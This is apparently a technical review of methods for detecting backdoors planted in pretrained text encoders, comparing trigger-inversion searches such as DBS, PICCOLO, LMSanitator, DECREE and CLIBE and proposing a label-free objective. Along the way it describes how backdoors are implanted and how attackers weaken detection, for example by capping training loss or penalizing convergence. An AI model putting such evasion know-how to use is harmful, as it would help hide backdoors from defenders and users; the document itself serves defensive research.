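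Sentiment words can't simply be excluded with a blacklist because, as Li and colleagues point out, nobody has a complete one for most domains. The model's own predictions don't help either, since it gives "seriously" on its own a probability of at least 0.98 of being positive. Li and colleagues therefore add a penalty for tokens that move the model's internal representation in the direction from one class to the other. Ordinary positive words move it strongly in that direction. The trigger moves it much less, because it produces the label through a different mechanism. With the penalty, "seriously" rose to second place. This result covers only one model and one trigger, but DBS and PICCOLO use clean models to address the same problem.

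### Which steps need a class label

The relaxations use no labels. The mixture of token embeddings, the softmax, the cooling and the noise can all be applied to a bare encoder as well as to a classifier. The search uses labels only to measure how good a trigger is.

| Step | DBS | PICCOLO |
|---|---|---|
| Making the input differentiable | no label (token mixtures) | no label (word mixtures) |
| Moving towards real tokens or words | no label for the softmax and noise, but the loss bound refers to a label | no label |
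| Search loss | label | label |
| Choosing the best candidate | label (lowest loss over all labels) | label (success rate above 90%) |
| Verdict on long triggers | label (loss threshold) | half: θ needs only the encoder, I needs a head |

DBS lowers the temperature when the loss falls below a bound. With cross-entropy, a bound is easy to choose because a loss of zero means the classifier is certain of the target label. A loss computed from encoder outputs has no such natural scale, so anyone who replaces the cross-entropy also has to find a new bound, or the temperature will fall too early or never.

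Only part of PICCOLO's discriminativity analysis works without a classification head. The defender can train the linear classifier that detects a word using only the encoder's CLS outputs for sentences with and without that word. But computing the importance vector requires a head's scores, so without a head the defender can measure how the encoder represents a word but has no importance vector to compare it with.

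Shen, Liu and colleagues mention poisoned pretrained models in their review of earlier work and briefly suggest that users can train a classifier on the pretrained model and then run DBS on the classifier. They didn't test this. Training the classifier supplies every label the table lists as required, but the defender's own training then determines which label the attacker's vector gets.

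## Borrowing labels by training a classifier on the encoder

Shen, Liu and colleagues suggest that a defender start with a public labelled dataset, such as AG News. The defender runs its texts through the suspect encoder f, trains a small classifier g on the output vectors, and then scans the combination g(f(x)) with DBS or PICCOLO as if it were a finished classifier. The small classifier, or surrogate head, is there only to supply labels for the search, so the dataset need not match the task the encoder will later serve, and the defender can discard the head after the scan.

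For this to expose a planted vector v_t, four things have to be true.

1. The head places v_t firmly in one of its classes.
2. Training the head leaves the encoder's response to the trigger intact.
3. The search converges, meaning that it reaches an insertion that sends the sentences to that class.
4. This insertion is the attacker's trigger and not an ordinary adversarial string, which would fool a clean model too.

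### Which class a planted vector gets

A head scores every class and picks the highest, so v_t always gets some class. That class may not win by a wide margin, because the head was trained on clean text, which produces nothing like v_t. Still, Zhang and colleagues found that the attack success rate was close to 100% in most cases, even though the label changed with the random seed. *The Ripple Effect* (2025) offers indirect support from a backdoor that targets a label instead of a vector. The attacker tied the word "Trump" to the label "Sci/Tech" in a BERT model, which was then fine-tuned on DBPedia, an unrelated task with 14 classes. One DBPedia class received 98.87% of the texts containing the trigger, against 17.01% of the same texts without it.

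The choice of surrogate task can still matter a lot. Wei and colleagues measured POR on a frozen BERT-large with a soft prompt trained for each of six tasks. The attack succeeded on 100% of inputs for a yes/no question task and 74.00% for AG News, but only 21.62% for text-message spam and 18.76% for five-star restaurant reviews.

The spam result probably reflects several triggers sharing a class. About 13% of the messages are spam, and Wei and colleagues also report a success rate of 52.40% when both classes are weighted equally. Solving for the two per-class rates gives about 94% on spam and 11% on legitimate messages, as expected if nearly all of the six planted vectors landed in the "legitimate" class. A search for a trigger that turns legitimate messages into spam would then find little in this model.

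### Six vectors and four classes

With six vectors and four classes, at least two vectors must share a class. For a linear head, the scores of the block-shaped vectors from POR-2 are easy to work out. Such a vector is constant within each of its four blocks, so the head's 768 weights for class k matter only through four sums, one per block:

score_k = s₁a_k1 + s₂a_k2 + s₃a_k3 + s₄a_k4 + B_k

Here s_b is the sign of block b, a_kb is the sum of the weights for class k in that block, and B_k is the bias. Suppose the biases are zero and the sums are (3, 1, 0, 0) for World, (0, 0, 2, 1) for Sports, (−1, 2, 0, 0) for Business and (0, 0, 0, 1) for Sci/Tech. The table gives the scores of six vectors under this invented head and the cross-entropy to the winning class.

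| Vector | World | Sports | Business | Sci/Tech | Winner | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+, +, −, −) | 4 | −3 | 1 | −1 | World | 0.06 |
| (−, −, +, +) | −4 | 3 | −1 | 1 | Sports | 0.14 |
| (+, −, +, −) | 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 | World | 0.35 |
| (−, +, −, +) | −2 | −1 | 3 | 1 | Business | 0.15 |
| (+, −, −, +) | 2 | −1 | −3 | 1 | World | 0.35 |
| (−, +, +, −) | −2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | Business | 0.15 |

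The classifier assigns three target vectors to World, two to Business, one to Sports and none to Sci/Tech. A search aimed at Sci/Tech has no single planted trigger to find, so any string it finds is most likely adversarial. A search aimed at World has three solutions, and the DBS and PICCOLO losses don't prevent repeated runs from returning the same one.

This matters more for counting triggers than for detecting a backdoor. The scan checks every class, and one reachable trigger in any class is enough to detect the backdoor. But a defender can't infer the number of triggers from the number of classes where the scan finds one. DBS also assumes that the attacker's label has a much lower loss than every other label, which fails when three labels have working triggers.

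Six vectors assigned at random to four classes would reach 3.3 classes on average, and eight would reach 90% of the classes on average. Shen and colleagues measured the same 90% for POR-2 on Subjects, another four-class dataset, and their AG News figure was only slightly higher. The careful spacing therefore gains the attacker little on tasks with so few classes.

### Leaving the encoder as the attacker made it

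The phrase "train a classifier based on the pre-trained model" doesn't specify whether the encoder's own weights change during training. They should stay fixed, because fine-tuning can weaken the backdoor. Wei and colleagues trained on 6,000 AG News examples with a POR-backdoored RoBERTa-base. After fine-tuning, the outputs on triggered text were already far from the planted vector, but after prompt-tuning they were still close to it. A defender who fine-tunes may therefore weaken the backdoor before testing for it, miss it, and approve the original encoder, which still has the backdoor.

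Freezing the encoder keeps f(x ⊕ t) exactly as the attacker left it, so only the head is new. The head must also be trained on the right output. A head trained on the CLS output will catch POR and NeuBA but may miss BToP, which shifts the output at MASK. The defender needs a second head, trained on the MASK output in a template, to cover BToP, and a third to cover attacks on ordinary tokens. The scan has to be repeated for each head.

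### Twenty searches on each of twelve encoders

Wei and colleagues tested this adaptation with PICCOLO. They used POR to plant six backdoors in each of 12 encoders, then trained a small neural network on AG News as each encoder's head. They ran PICCOLO five times for each of the four classes, or 20 times per encoder. LMSanitator, which searches for the planted vector instead of the trigger, ran for 20 fuzz loops on each encoder and needed no head.

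| Encoder | PICCOLO: converged | LMSanitator: converged | LMSanitator: true vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| BERT-large-cased | 0 | 15 | 4 |
| BERT-base-cased | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| DeBERTa-large | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| DeBERTa-base | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ALBERT-large-v1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ALBERT-base-v1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ERNIE-2.0-large-en | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ERNIE-2.0-base-en | 0 | 4 | 2 |
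| XLNet-large-cased | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| XLNet-base-cased | 1 | 20 | 2 |

PICCOLO converged in 8 of 240 searches, spread over five encoders, each time on an adversarial string rather than a true trigger. LMSanitator converged in 93 of 240 loops and found at least one true vector in every encoder. If the last column counts distinct vectors, as the XLNet rows suggest, LMSanitator found 33 of the 72 planted vectors, and DeBERTa-large was the only encoder in which it found all six.

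Classes without a vector can't explain PICCOLO's result. If the vectors were assigned to classes at random, fewer than four of the 20 searches on an encoder would target a class without one, so more than 16 would have a vector to find.

PICCOLO's dictionary is a more plausible explanation. It lists common words and may not contain the triggers Wei and colleagues used in their main experiments ("cf", "mn", "tq", "qt", "mm" and "pt"). Their account of the comparison does not name the triggers or mention extending the dictionary. Li and colleagues left PICCOLO out of their own tests with the similar trigger "mb" because that word was not in its dictionary. If the POR triggers were also missing, PICCOLO could not have found them however well it optimized. However, Wei and colleagues plotted PICCOLO's loss around a correct trigger on a POR model, which is some evidence against this explanation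 because the plot requires a dictionary that can express the trigger.

They also removed PICCOLO's word discriminativity analysis, explaining that it requires a backdoor in the classifier head, while POR puts the backdoor in the encoder. A head trained on clean text has indeed learned nothing about the trigger. Without the analysis, PICCOLO could have reached fewer correct verdicts, since the analysis can flag a model from part of a trigger. Removing it could not have changed the number of true triggers found, because that number comes from the search.

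The comparison measures whether each method's search succeeds, but it includes no clean encoders, so it doesn't provide a detection rate for either method. PICCOLO converged on five encoders, but these don't count as detections because an adversarial string may also exist in a clean encoder with the same head.

### Telling a trigger from an adversarial string

A surrogate head for news topics can lead the search to adversarial strings instead of the trigger, since any competent classifier will label an article as sports news if enough sporting vocabulary is inserted. Even on ordinary classifiers, whose labels the attacker targeted, the searches often return something other than the trigger. In several settings that Li and colleagues report, DBS and PICCOLO each recovered between zero and three of 30 tokens from the trigger "Tell me seriously." DBS did better on the single-token trigger "mb",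 recovering between one and five of ten.

A defender who has the encoder can check a recovered string in two ways that don't depend on the head. The first is to insert the string into unrelated sentences and compare the encoder's outputs. A trigger pulls those outputs together near v_t, while an adversarial string only has to push each of them over a class boundary. The second is to train another head on a different task. A real trigger should send most sentences to one class there too, as the seed experiments suggest, but a string of sporting words is less likely to. Neither check helps when the search fails to converge, as it usually did for PICCOLO.

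### The loss around a trigger

Wei and colleagues attribute PICCOLO's failures to the shape of its loss. They plotted the loss at points around a correct trigger, where a wide basin suggests that an optimizer can reach the trigger from many starting points. They compared PICCOLO on a model with BadNet, an ordinary backdoor tied to a label, and a model with POR. The loss rose much more sharply around the POR trigger, which sat in a small basin surrounded by peaks. LMSanitator's basin was larger.

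They add that PICCOLO's word encoding puts extra layers in front of the encoder, which makes the model deeper and harder to optimize. But PICCOLO uses the same layers on BadNet, so these layers can't explain the difference between the two backdoors. The layers are also only matrix multiplications, with no non-linear step between them.

The plots are weak evidence on their own. Each is a two-dimensional slice through a space with thousands of dimensions, drawn around one solution. It shows how steep the loss is near the trigger, but not how often a search that starts elsewhere reaches it. The convergence counts are better evidence that something goes wrong, and the plots suggest why.

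That reason doesn't show which part of the adaptation failed, because LMSanitator differs from PICCOLO in two ways. Its loss uses the encoder's outputs instead of a head's label, and it adjusts free embedding vectors instead of mixtures of real words. The second change alone makes the problem easier, since the search no longer has to end at a word. PICCOLO couldn't make that change because it has to recover the word, whereas LMSanitator only needs the output. Running free embeddings with a borrowed label, and word mixtures with a loss on the encoder's outputs, would separate the causes. If the second run converged, token search would still be viable on encoders and the borrowed label would be the part that failed.

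### Why DBS is missing from the comparison

Wei and colleagues did not compare LMSanitator with DBS. They argue that DBS and PICCOLO differ only in how they filter out local optima (DBS lowers the temperature, while PICCOLO uses discriminativity analysis), and that filtering doesn't help if the search can't find the global optimum. They also write that both methods struggled to converge on task-agnostic backdoors, but they report runs and plots only for PICCOLO.

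This argument treats two different steps as the same. Once its search has ended, PICCOLO evaluates the words it found. DBS changes the temperature during the search, which changes the mixture of tokens and therefore the loss surface. Shen, Liu and colleagues designed these temperature changes to help the search reach the global optimum. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) likewise describes the two methods as different designs for finding triggers whose weights are as discrete as possible. DBS also searches the encoder's whole vocabulary, so it doesn't need the trigger word to be in a dictionary. BERT splits "cf" into "c" and "##f", and DBS, with ten token positions, could in principle assemble the pair.

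DBS may still struggle when the region of low loss around the trigger is small and steep, because it relies on that region being wide at high temperature. The SOS attack deliberately shrinks this region, and DBS was less accurate on it than on Hidden Killer and Combination Lock, though still well above chance. This suggests that a small region weakens DBS but does not necessarily defeat it.

A surrogate head creates another problem, which Wei and colleagues don't discuss. DBS treats a high loss as a sign of a wrong answer, but someone attacking an encoder trains its output towards v_t and has no control over the head's confidence in v_t. In the invented example, two of the three World triggers have a loss of 0.35 even when the search has found them exactly. With a bound of 0.3, DBS would treat either one as a local optimum, raise the temperature, add noise and move on. The defender could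 raise the bound, but DBS would then accept more adversarial strings.

Shen, Liu and colleagues tested a related case by training backdoors that stopped improving once the loss on triggered text fell to a chosen value. With ten backdoored and ten clean models per task, DBS's detection accuracy was between 0.90 and 0.95 on ordinary backdoors, between 0.80 and 0.85 when the chosen loss was 0.5, and between 0.55 and 0.65 when it was 1. Evading detection this way weakened the attack, whose success rate fell to between 0.43 and 0.53 at a loss of 1. When the defender trains a surrogate head, that training may itself raise the loss on triggered text, but this doesn't weaken the attack on the finished product, which uses a different head.

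As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published results from running DBS on encoders with planted vectors. In *LT-Defense* (2024), Xu, Fang and colleagues tested a detector that needs no search on encoders with POR, BToP and NeuBA backdoors. They compared its detection accuracy only with LMSanitator's, and repeated Wei and colleagues' observation that PICCOLO and DBS are less effective on such backdoors. Yan and colleagues and Li and colleagues ran both PICCOLO and DBS, but only on classifiers with label backdoors.

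The closest later experiment, in *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), uses no surrogate head. It covers retrieval encoders, which turn questions and documents into vectors so that a search system can match them. The paper's defence draws on PICCOLO and on Neural Cleanse, a 2019 trigger search for image classifiers, but optimizes a single free embedding without a cooling schedule. Its loss measures how far inserting this embedding moves the suspect encoder's output compared with a clean encoder's, so it needs no class label.

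## Token search with an objective that needs no label

The retriever defence relies on displacement, the distance a trigger moves a sentence's output. A token search can use displacement as its objective instead of the cross-entropy to a label. Another option is convergence, the similarity between the outputs of different sentences that contain the same insertion.

### Two signals written as losses

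Take N clean probe sentences x_1 to x_N and a candidate insertion t. The cosine similarity of two output vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Then define

C(t) = average over pairs p ≠ q of cos(f(x_p ⊕ t), f(x_q ⊕ t))

D(t) = average over p of cos(f(x_p), f(x_p ⊕ t))

The convergence loss is −C(t), and the displacement loss is D(t). A search that minimizes them looks for an insertion with C near 1 and D as low as possible. (LMSanitator has its own versions of both losses, which it uses to look for the planted vector and not for tokens.)

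Either loss alone can mislead. Suppose each output is a two-dimensional vector of length 1, so an angle describes it completely. The output for sentence x is at 0° and the output for sentence y is at 60°.

| Insertion | x moves to | y moves to | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0° | 60° | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| word A | 30° | 30° | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| word B | 120° | 180° | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| trigger | 270° | 270° | 1.00 | −0.43 |

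Word A makes the embeddings of the two sentences similar by moving both slightly towards the middle, and its convergence loss is the same as the trigger's. Word B rotates both embeddings by 120° and leaves them as far apart as before, yet its displacement loss is lower than the trigger's.

Adding the losses puts the trigger first, with −1.43 against −1.00 for word B and −0.13 for word A. But a word that turned both sentences by 180° would score −1.50 and beat the trigger, because a large displacement can compensate for a complete lack of convergence. It is safer to require both signals separately:

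J(t) = max(0, c − C(t)) + max(0, D(t) − d)

With c = 0.95 and d = 0.5, the trigger scores 0, word A scores 0.37, and word B and the 180° word both score 0.45. But J will miss BadPre, which gives triggered sentences wrong vectors without making them converge on a common one. BadPre would look like word B in the table.

### DECREE, for image encoders

Label-free inversion began with images, when Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) presented DECREE in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*. They first showed why labels borrowed from a downstream task are unreliable. They backdoored an image encoder so that triggered pictures gave the same output as a picture of the digit one from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They then trained three classifiers on the encoder, for SVHN, traffic signs and everyday objects, and scanned each with two existing tools, Neural Cleanse and ABS. Both tools flagged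 the SVHN classifier but missed the backdoor in the other two, whose training data did not contain the attacker's target.

DECREE therefore scans the encoder itself. Feng and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity among the embeddings of 1,024 random pictures. Stamping the trigger on every picture raised the average from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one.

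The search optimizes a pattern t and a mask m that determines, pixel by pixel, how much of the original picture x remains:

x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · t

It then looks for the smallest stamp that raises the average similarity of the stamped pictures above 0.99. The size limit is essential because a stamp that covers the whole picture makes all the inputs identical, which gives perfect similarity in any encoder, clean or backdoored. Clean and backdoored encoders differ in how much of the picture the stamp has to cover.

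(Read literally, the published formula minimizes m, the part of the picture that stays, which would make the stamp larger. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which reimplements DECREE, penalizes 1 − m instead. It also turns the similarity requirement into a penalty that is zero once the similarity passes 0.99, the same device as in J.)

The decision rule divides the size of the recovered stamp by the largest possible size and compares the result with 0.1. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, this threshold is about 102 pixels. The recovered stamp is usually much smaller than the real trigger because the encoder learns only part of the pattern. On average, DECREE's stamp covered 3.7% of the picture when the trigger was a white square covering 9.8%, and 4.9% when the square covered 19.1%.

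Feng and colleagues tested 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders, trained on three datasets with three network architectures. DECREE caught 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones. In all three misses, the attack's target was a set of captions, such as several phrasings of "a photo of" an object. Feng and colleagues attribute the misses to outputs that are less concentrated than with a single target picture. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds. DECREE worked nearly as well with 50 pictures as with 1,000, and it still separated clean from backdoored encoders when the pictures came from a dataset not used to train the encoder.

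These results cover strong backdoors with small, fixed triggers. For attacks with a target picture, the researchers kept only encoders whose attack success rate was at least 99%. Outside these conditions, DECREE missed an attack that spreads its trigger over the whole picture and another whose success rate was below 10%.

An attacker who knows about DECREE can also add a training penalty that keeps the triggered outputs apart, but this weakens the attack, which depends on sending them all to one target. With a mild penalty, the stamp grew from 5.6% to 8.4% of the picture, still below the threshold, and the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 93.6%. With a stronger penalty, the stamp reached 14.0% and DECREE missed the backdoor, but the attack success rate was only 69.9%.

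### What changes between pixels and tokens

Feng and colleagues say that DECREE does not handle text triggers, because text is discrete. Any mask and pattern produce an image the encoder can process, but most points in embedding space correspond to no token. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) makes the same point about text encoders and searches the embedding layer instead. The token mixtures from DBS solve the problem of discreteness, but two other problems remain.

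Trigger size is measured differently in images and text. In an image, the mask can shrink gradually from the whole picture to a few pixels, and DECREE's verdict depends on its final size. A text trigger has a whole number of tokens, and a single-token trigger is the same length as any of the other 30,521 tokens in BERT's vocabulary. The length of a one-token solution therefore can't by itself show that an encoder is backdoored. The verdict has to depend on how low the loss goes or on how the required length compares with a clean encoder's.

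The starting point also differs. The image encoders were trained with contrastive learning, which spreads different pictures apart, which is why the similarity was 0.22. An ordinary language model such as BERT was trained to fill in blanks, and its CLS outputs often point in similar directions even without a backdoor, so a similarity of 0.9 may not be evidence of one.

Suppose each clean output is the sum of a vector of length 3 that all sentences share and a vector of length 1 that is particular to the sentence, all at right angles to one another. Two clean outputs then have a similarity of 9/10 = 0.90. If an ordinary word adds the same vector of length 1 to every output, at right angles to the others, the similarity rises to 10/11 = 0.91. A perfect trigger gives 1.00, which is only 0.09 higher, even though the word leaves the differences between the sentences intact.

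The defender can widen this gap by subtracting the average clean output from every output before computing the cosines. The clean outputs then have a similarity of 0, the ordinary word gives 0.50 and the trigger still gives 1.00. The average must come from the clean sentences alone, because subtracting the average of the triggered outputs would remove the target vector.

### DBS with the label removed

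DBS can take over J without any change to its token mixtures or its softmax. Only the quantity at the other end of the gradient is different. The procedure becomes:

1. Run the probe sentences through the encoder once, store their outputs and subtract the average.
2. Insert the trigger positions, each with a score for every token, and adjust the scores by gradient descent to lower J.
3. At fixed intervals, compare J with a bound, and cool or backtrack by the same rules as before.
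4. When every position is one-hot and J is still below the bound, store the tokens.
5. Restart from new scores, because one run finds at most one trigger.

The argument for cooling also applies to J. The attacker trained f(x ⊕ t) to lie near v_t, so the trigger's one-hot weights give a low J at every temperature, just as they give a low cross-entropy in a backdoored classifier. J contains no head, so a surrogate head's low confidence on v_t is no longer a problem.

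J also has a known minimum, which backtracking requires. The plain sum of the two losses does not, since D at the trigger depends on where the attacker put v_t. J reaches its minimum of zero whenever both conditions hold. Its gradient is then zero too, so the scores stop changing, but halving the temperature still sharpens the weights. If the sharper mixture no longer satisfies both conditions, J rises and its gradient becomes nonzero again.

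A classifier with four labels needs four searches, while a bare encoder needs one for each output the attacker may have moved (CLS, MASK or the ordinary tokens), however many classes the eventual task has. But J does not direct a restart to a different trigger, so repeated runs may all return the easiest one to find.

The comparison between labels disappears as well. The only comparison left is with other encoders, and it has to support the entire verdict.

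The bound needs calibrating for the same reason. A J of 0.1 means the outputs miss the chosen conditions by 0.1 in total, and how unusual that is depends on c, d, the architecture and the probe sentences. The natural way to calibrate is to run the search on clean encoders of the same architecture and record how low J gets with real tokens. If J reaches 0.2 on clean encoders, a verdict threshold of 0.3 would flag them all as backdoored. The bound that controls the temperature can be looser than the verdict threshold.

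### Insertions that pass without a backdoor

The blends of many tokens that gave tiny losses in clean classifiers may also satisfy J in a clean encoder. The encoder may map every sentence containing such a blend to the same unusual output, which would look like both convergence and displacement. Cooling guards against this, as does replacing each mixture with its highest-weighted token at the end and recomputing J on real text.

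*CSO-LLM*, by Li and colleagues, compares two versions of a trigger search on language models used as classifiers, one that chooses real tokens and one that optimizes free embedding vectors. Both detected backdoors about equally well. The embedding version took less computation but could not recover the trigger. A vector that matches no token can therefore still be evidence of a backdoor, provided that the objective keeps clean models from scoring just as well. The objective in *CSO-LLM* includes a penalty built from class labels, which a bare encoder cannot supply.

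Long insertions are harder to exclude because, like a stamp that covers a whole picture, they satisfy both conditions. DBS inserts ten trigger tokens, which make up 40% of the text when the original sentence has 15. With enough shared text, any encoder will give similar outputs that are far from the originals.

To adapt DECREE's remedy to text, the defender can run the search with one token position, then two, then three, and record the smallest number at which J falls below the threshold. An encoder with a planted vector should need as many tokens as its trigger has, or fewer if part of the trigger is enough, while a clean encoder should need many more. Longer probe sentences would widen the difference. The defender can then delete the recovered tokens one at a time to see which matter.

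There are about 30,000^k possible triggers of k tokens, so *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds triggers for language models by starting from a selected list of single tokens and adding to them. This saves time, but it can miss a trigger word such as "immensity", whose three tokens in BERT may each have little effect alone. Optimizing all positions together avoids this weakness.

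The remaining false alarms come from ordinary tokens with strong effects. In classifiers, these are words that naturally belong to the target class, and *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* filters them out by comparing each candidate's internal activations with those of clean samples from that class. An encoder without a classifier has no target class, but a related clean model may be available for comparison, such as the original release that the attacker started from.

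*Backdoor in the Loop* compares the suspect encoder with such a relative. It measures displacement as 1 minus the cosine, and the score is the suspect encoder's displacement minus half the clean encoder's. For example, an ordinary token that moves both encoders by 0.6 scores 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, while a trigger that moves the suspect encoder by 0.6 and the clean encoder by 0.1 scores 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55. The paper optimizes one free vector for 120 steps on 128 questions and keeps its length close to that of a typical token embedding. It then flags incoming questions that contain a token resembling this vector, so its results are about filtering questions, not deciding whether an encoder has a backdoor.

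The correction works only if the reference is clean and closely related to the suspect encoder. Two encoders with different pretraining may respond differently to the same rare word even if neither has a backdoor. An encoder trained from scratch may have no suitable reference.

### Which parts have been tested

The ingredients have published tests, but on different problems.

| Ingredient | Who tested it | On what |
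|---|---|---|
| Convergence with a size limit | Feng and colleagues | image encoders |
| Token mixtures with cooling and backtracking | Shen and colleagues | text classifiers, with labels |
| Displacement minus a clean encoder's | *Backdoor in the Loop* | retrieval encoders, one free vector |
| J, subtraction of the average, smallest passing length | nobody, as of October 2026 | |

The combination follows from how the attacks work, but no published experiment shows that it converges when run on an encoder with planted vectors. The narrow basin that Wei and colleagues plotted around a POR trigger is a reason to doubt that it does. They plotted it with a surrogate head, so the basin of J could be wider, but that is also untested.

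*Patronus* is the closest published method. It searches for trigger words in pretrained language models with a contrastive loss on normalized output vectors, which groups samples by the trigger they contain. It chooses tokens with HotFlip, which uses gradient estimates to swap real tokens, much as UAT does. Like PICCOLO, it uses a mapping matrix to keep the tokens of a word together. *Patronus* shows how to connect a loss on output vectors to a discrete search, but it uses neither temperature nor mixtures, so it doesn't test the cooling schedule.

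### When the trigger is a style

All of these searches assume that some string t, inserted into any sentence, activates the backdoor. *UNICORN*, a framework for inverting several types of trigger, argues that inversion methods fail to generalize because they make such assumptions about how the trigger is built. In what Zeng and colleagues call dynamic attacks, the trigger is a transformation of the whole sentence. One attack rewrites text as poetry, song lyrics or formal prose. Another appends a continuation written by a language model. A third rearranges the syntax, so that "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure."

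If R(x) is the rewritten form of a sentence x, a dynamic backdoor in an encoder would satisfy f(R(x)) ≈ v for every x. The outputs would still converge and could still move a long way. But J is defined over insertions t, and no insertion turns x into R(x). Some words might have low loss if the rewriting favours them, as with "when you", but this isn't guaranteed.

CLIBE, the method of Zeng and colleagues, changes the model's weights instead of the text. They reason that a dynamic trigger is complex enough to involve many neurons that are inactive on clean text, and that a small change to the weights can activate these neurons without the trigger. CLIBE looks for such a change for each pair of a source label and a target label.

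1. Collect sentences that the classifier confidently assigns to the source label, and set aside at most 80 of them for training.
2. Scale the entries of the query, key and value matrices in one attention layer, within a fixed budget, until those sentences receive the target label and their output vectors are similar.
3. Run the remaining sentences through the altered model and record the target label's score minus the highest other score for each.
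4. Compute the entropy of these differences, which is low when they are concentrated. If the lowest entropy over all pairs is below 2.0, flag the model.

In the second step, CLIBE lets the altered layer affect only ten token positions and fills the rest with values from another sentence in the unaltered model. Without this restriction, the change would memorize the training sentences. In one example, the entropy was 1.11 for a BERT toxicity classifier with a style backdoor and 2.89 for a clean model.

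Zeng and colleagues trained 40 backdoored models for each combination of trigger type, dataset and architecture. They compared CLIBE with PICCOLO and DBS, whose thresholds they chose to maximize those two methods' scores. DBS was erratic, detecting all 40 RoBERTa models with style backdoors on film reviews but none of the 40 on toxic comments. CLIBE detected 40 and 36, respectively. CLIBE did worst on backdoors that work only on sentences from one source class, detecting 58% of those with a syntactic trigger.

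Zeng and colleagues also scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face. CLIBE flagged three, two of which behaved normally in follow-up tests. The third, a toxicity classifier with more than 190,000 downloads in a month, misclassified 96% of texts with machine-written continuations. They suspect it has a backdoor but have not proved it.

CLIBE does not work on a bare encoder because it needs a classifier to define the source and target labels, but half of its training objective needs no labels. That half is the convergence loss from DECREE, which makes the output vectors similar, applied to a change in the weights instead of a stamp on the input. A defender could keep only that term, but Zeng and colleagues warn that a model may collapse and give every input the same label if the weight changes are too large. A collapsed encoder would minimize the convergence loss whether or not it had a backdoor.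 Separating clean encoders from backdoored ones would then depend entirely on the limit on the weight changes, and Zeng and colleagues tuned their limits (2.0 for BERT and 1.1 for RoBERTa) on classifiers, using a target label.

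## Searching for the implanted vector: LMSanitator's mining procedure

DBS, PICCOLO and the label-free objective J all require the search to end at real tokens, but LMSanitator, Wei and colleagues' defence for encoders, does not. It inserts a soft prompt, a short run of trainable embedding vectors, into clean sentences and adjusts it until the encoder's output is far from its original value and the same for every sentence. LMSanitator then records that output as a candidate for the attacker's target vector, without searching for words that would produce it.

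### Why the vector is easier to reach than the trigger

Wei and colleagues call it impractical to look for a trigger by optimizing word embeddings directly, because the search usually fails to converge or ends at invalid tokens. LMSanitator still optimizes embeddings directly, because its goal is to recover the attacker's output vector, not the trigger word. An embedding that matches no token, such as the free vector whose nearest real word was "lankan", is useless to a defender who needs the word, but it can still produce the attacker's output.

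The set of acceptable solutions is also larger. The attacker trained the encoder on the trigger's exact embedding, but the layers above the embedding table are continuous, so nearby embeddings also give outputs near v_t. A soft prompt can stop anywhere in this region, while a token search has to find the trigger itself. Other regions that contain no token may lead to the same output. The soft-prompt search needs no temperature because there is no mixture of token embeddings to sharpen.

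This freedom can also cause false alarms. A free vector easily gets a low loss in a clean classifier, because it only has to push each sentence across a class boundary. LMSanitator's conditions are harder to meet by accident, since the outputs for all the sentences must move to the same place, far from where they started. Some clean encoders may still meet them, so the method filters its candidates afterwards. Wei and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 92.8% on 960 models.

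### Distance loss and diversity loss

The method loads two frozen copies of the suspect encoder, a target model and an auxiliary model. The auxiliary model receives the clean sentence, and the target model receives the same sentence with the soft prompt P inserted at a random position among its token embeddings. P has seven vectors, or 5,376 trainable parameters for a base-sized encoder. Wei and colleagues chose seven because most words have one to three tokens, so seven positions can hold a trigger of up to three words. For longer triggers, they rely on earlier evidence that a small part of a sentence is often enough to activate the backdoor.

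The distance loss rewards displacement:

L_D = −average over x of MSE(f(x ⊕ P), f(x))

MSE is the mean squared difference over the coordinates of the output vector. The auxiliary model is a copy of the suspect encoder, not a clean reference, so L_D measures how far the soft prompt moves the encoder's output from its normal value. The auxiliary model never changes and never receives the soft prompt, so with dropout switched off, a defender could compute its outputs once and store them.

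The diversity loss is lowest when all the sentences in a batch produce the same output. Wei and colleagues stack the outputs into a matrix, transpose it so that each row holds the values of one output coordinate for all the sentences, and take the negative of the Shannon entropy. If the values in a row are equal, the corresponding probabilities are equal too, which maximizes the entropy and so minimizes the loss.

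For a batch of four sentences, each row of the transposed matrix holds one coordinate's four values, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. If all four values are 1, each sentence gets a probability of 0.25 and the entropy is ln 4, about 1.386. If the values are 2, 0, 0 and 0, the probabilities are 0.71, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and the entropy drops to 0.92. Without the transposition, the entropy would measure how evenly the numbers within one output vector are spread, regardless of whether the sentences' outputs match.

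LMSanitator adds the two losses with equal weights, so a large displacement can make up for a lack of convergence. The scales of the two terms make this more likely. For example, if the target vector consists of +1s and −1s, and the coordinates of the clean outputs average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 across sentences, moving every output to the target lowers L_D by more than 1. Making the outputs agree lowers the diversity loss by only about 0.125 under a softmax. Most of the decrease in the total loss therefore comes from moving away from the clean outputs, which may be why Wei and colleagues found that the distance loss falls first and the diversity loss falls mainly in the last two of the four epochs.

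They also varied the weight of the distance loss while keeping the sum of the two weights at 2. With equal weights, the method missed the fewest backdoors on all four architectures. On some architectures another ratio produced fewer false alarms, but the false alarm rate at equal weights was still fairly low.

### One fuzz loop

The loss is flat almost everywhere. When Wei and colleagues planted a single vector in RoBERTa-large, the search converged on average only once in 20 attempts. So they borrowed an idea from fuzz testing, a software-security technique that runs a program on many semi-random inputs and watches for crashes. LMSanitator restarts the search many times from different points, and each restart is a fuzz loop.

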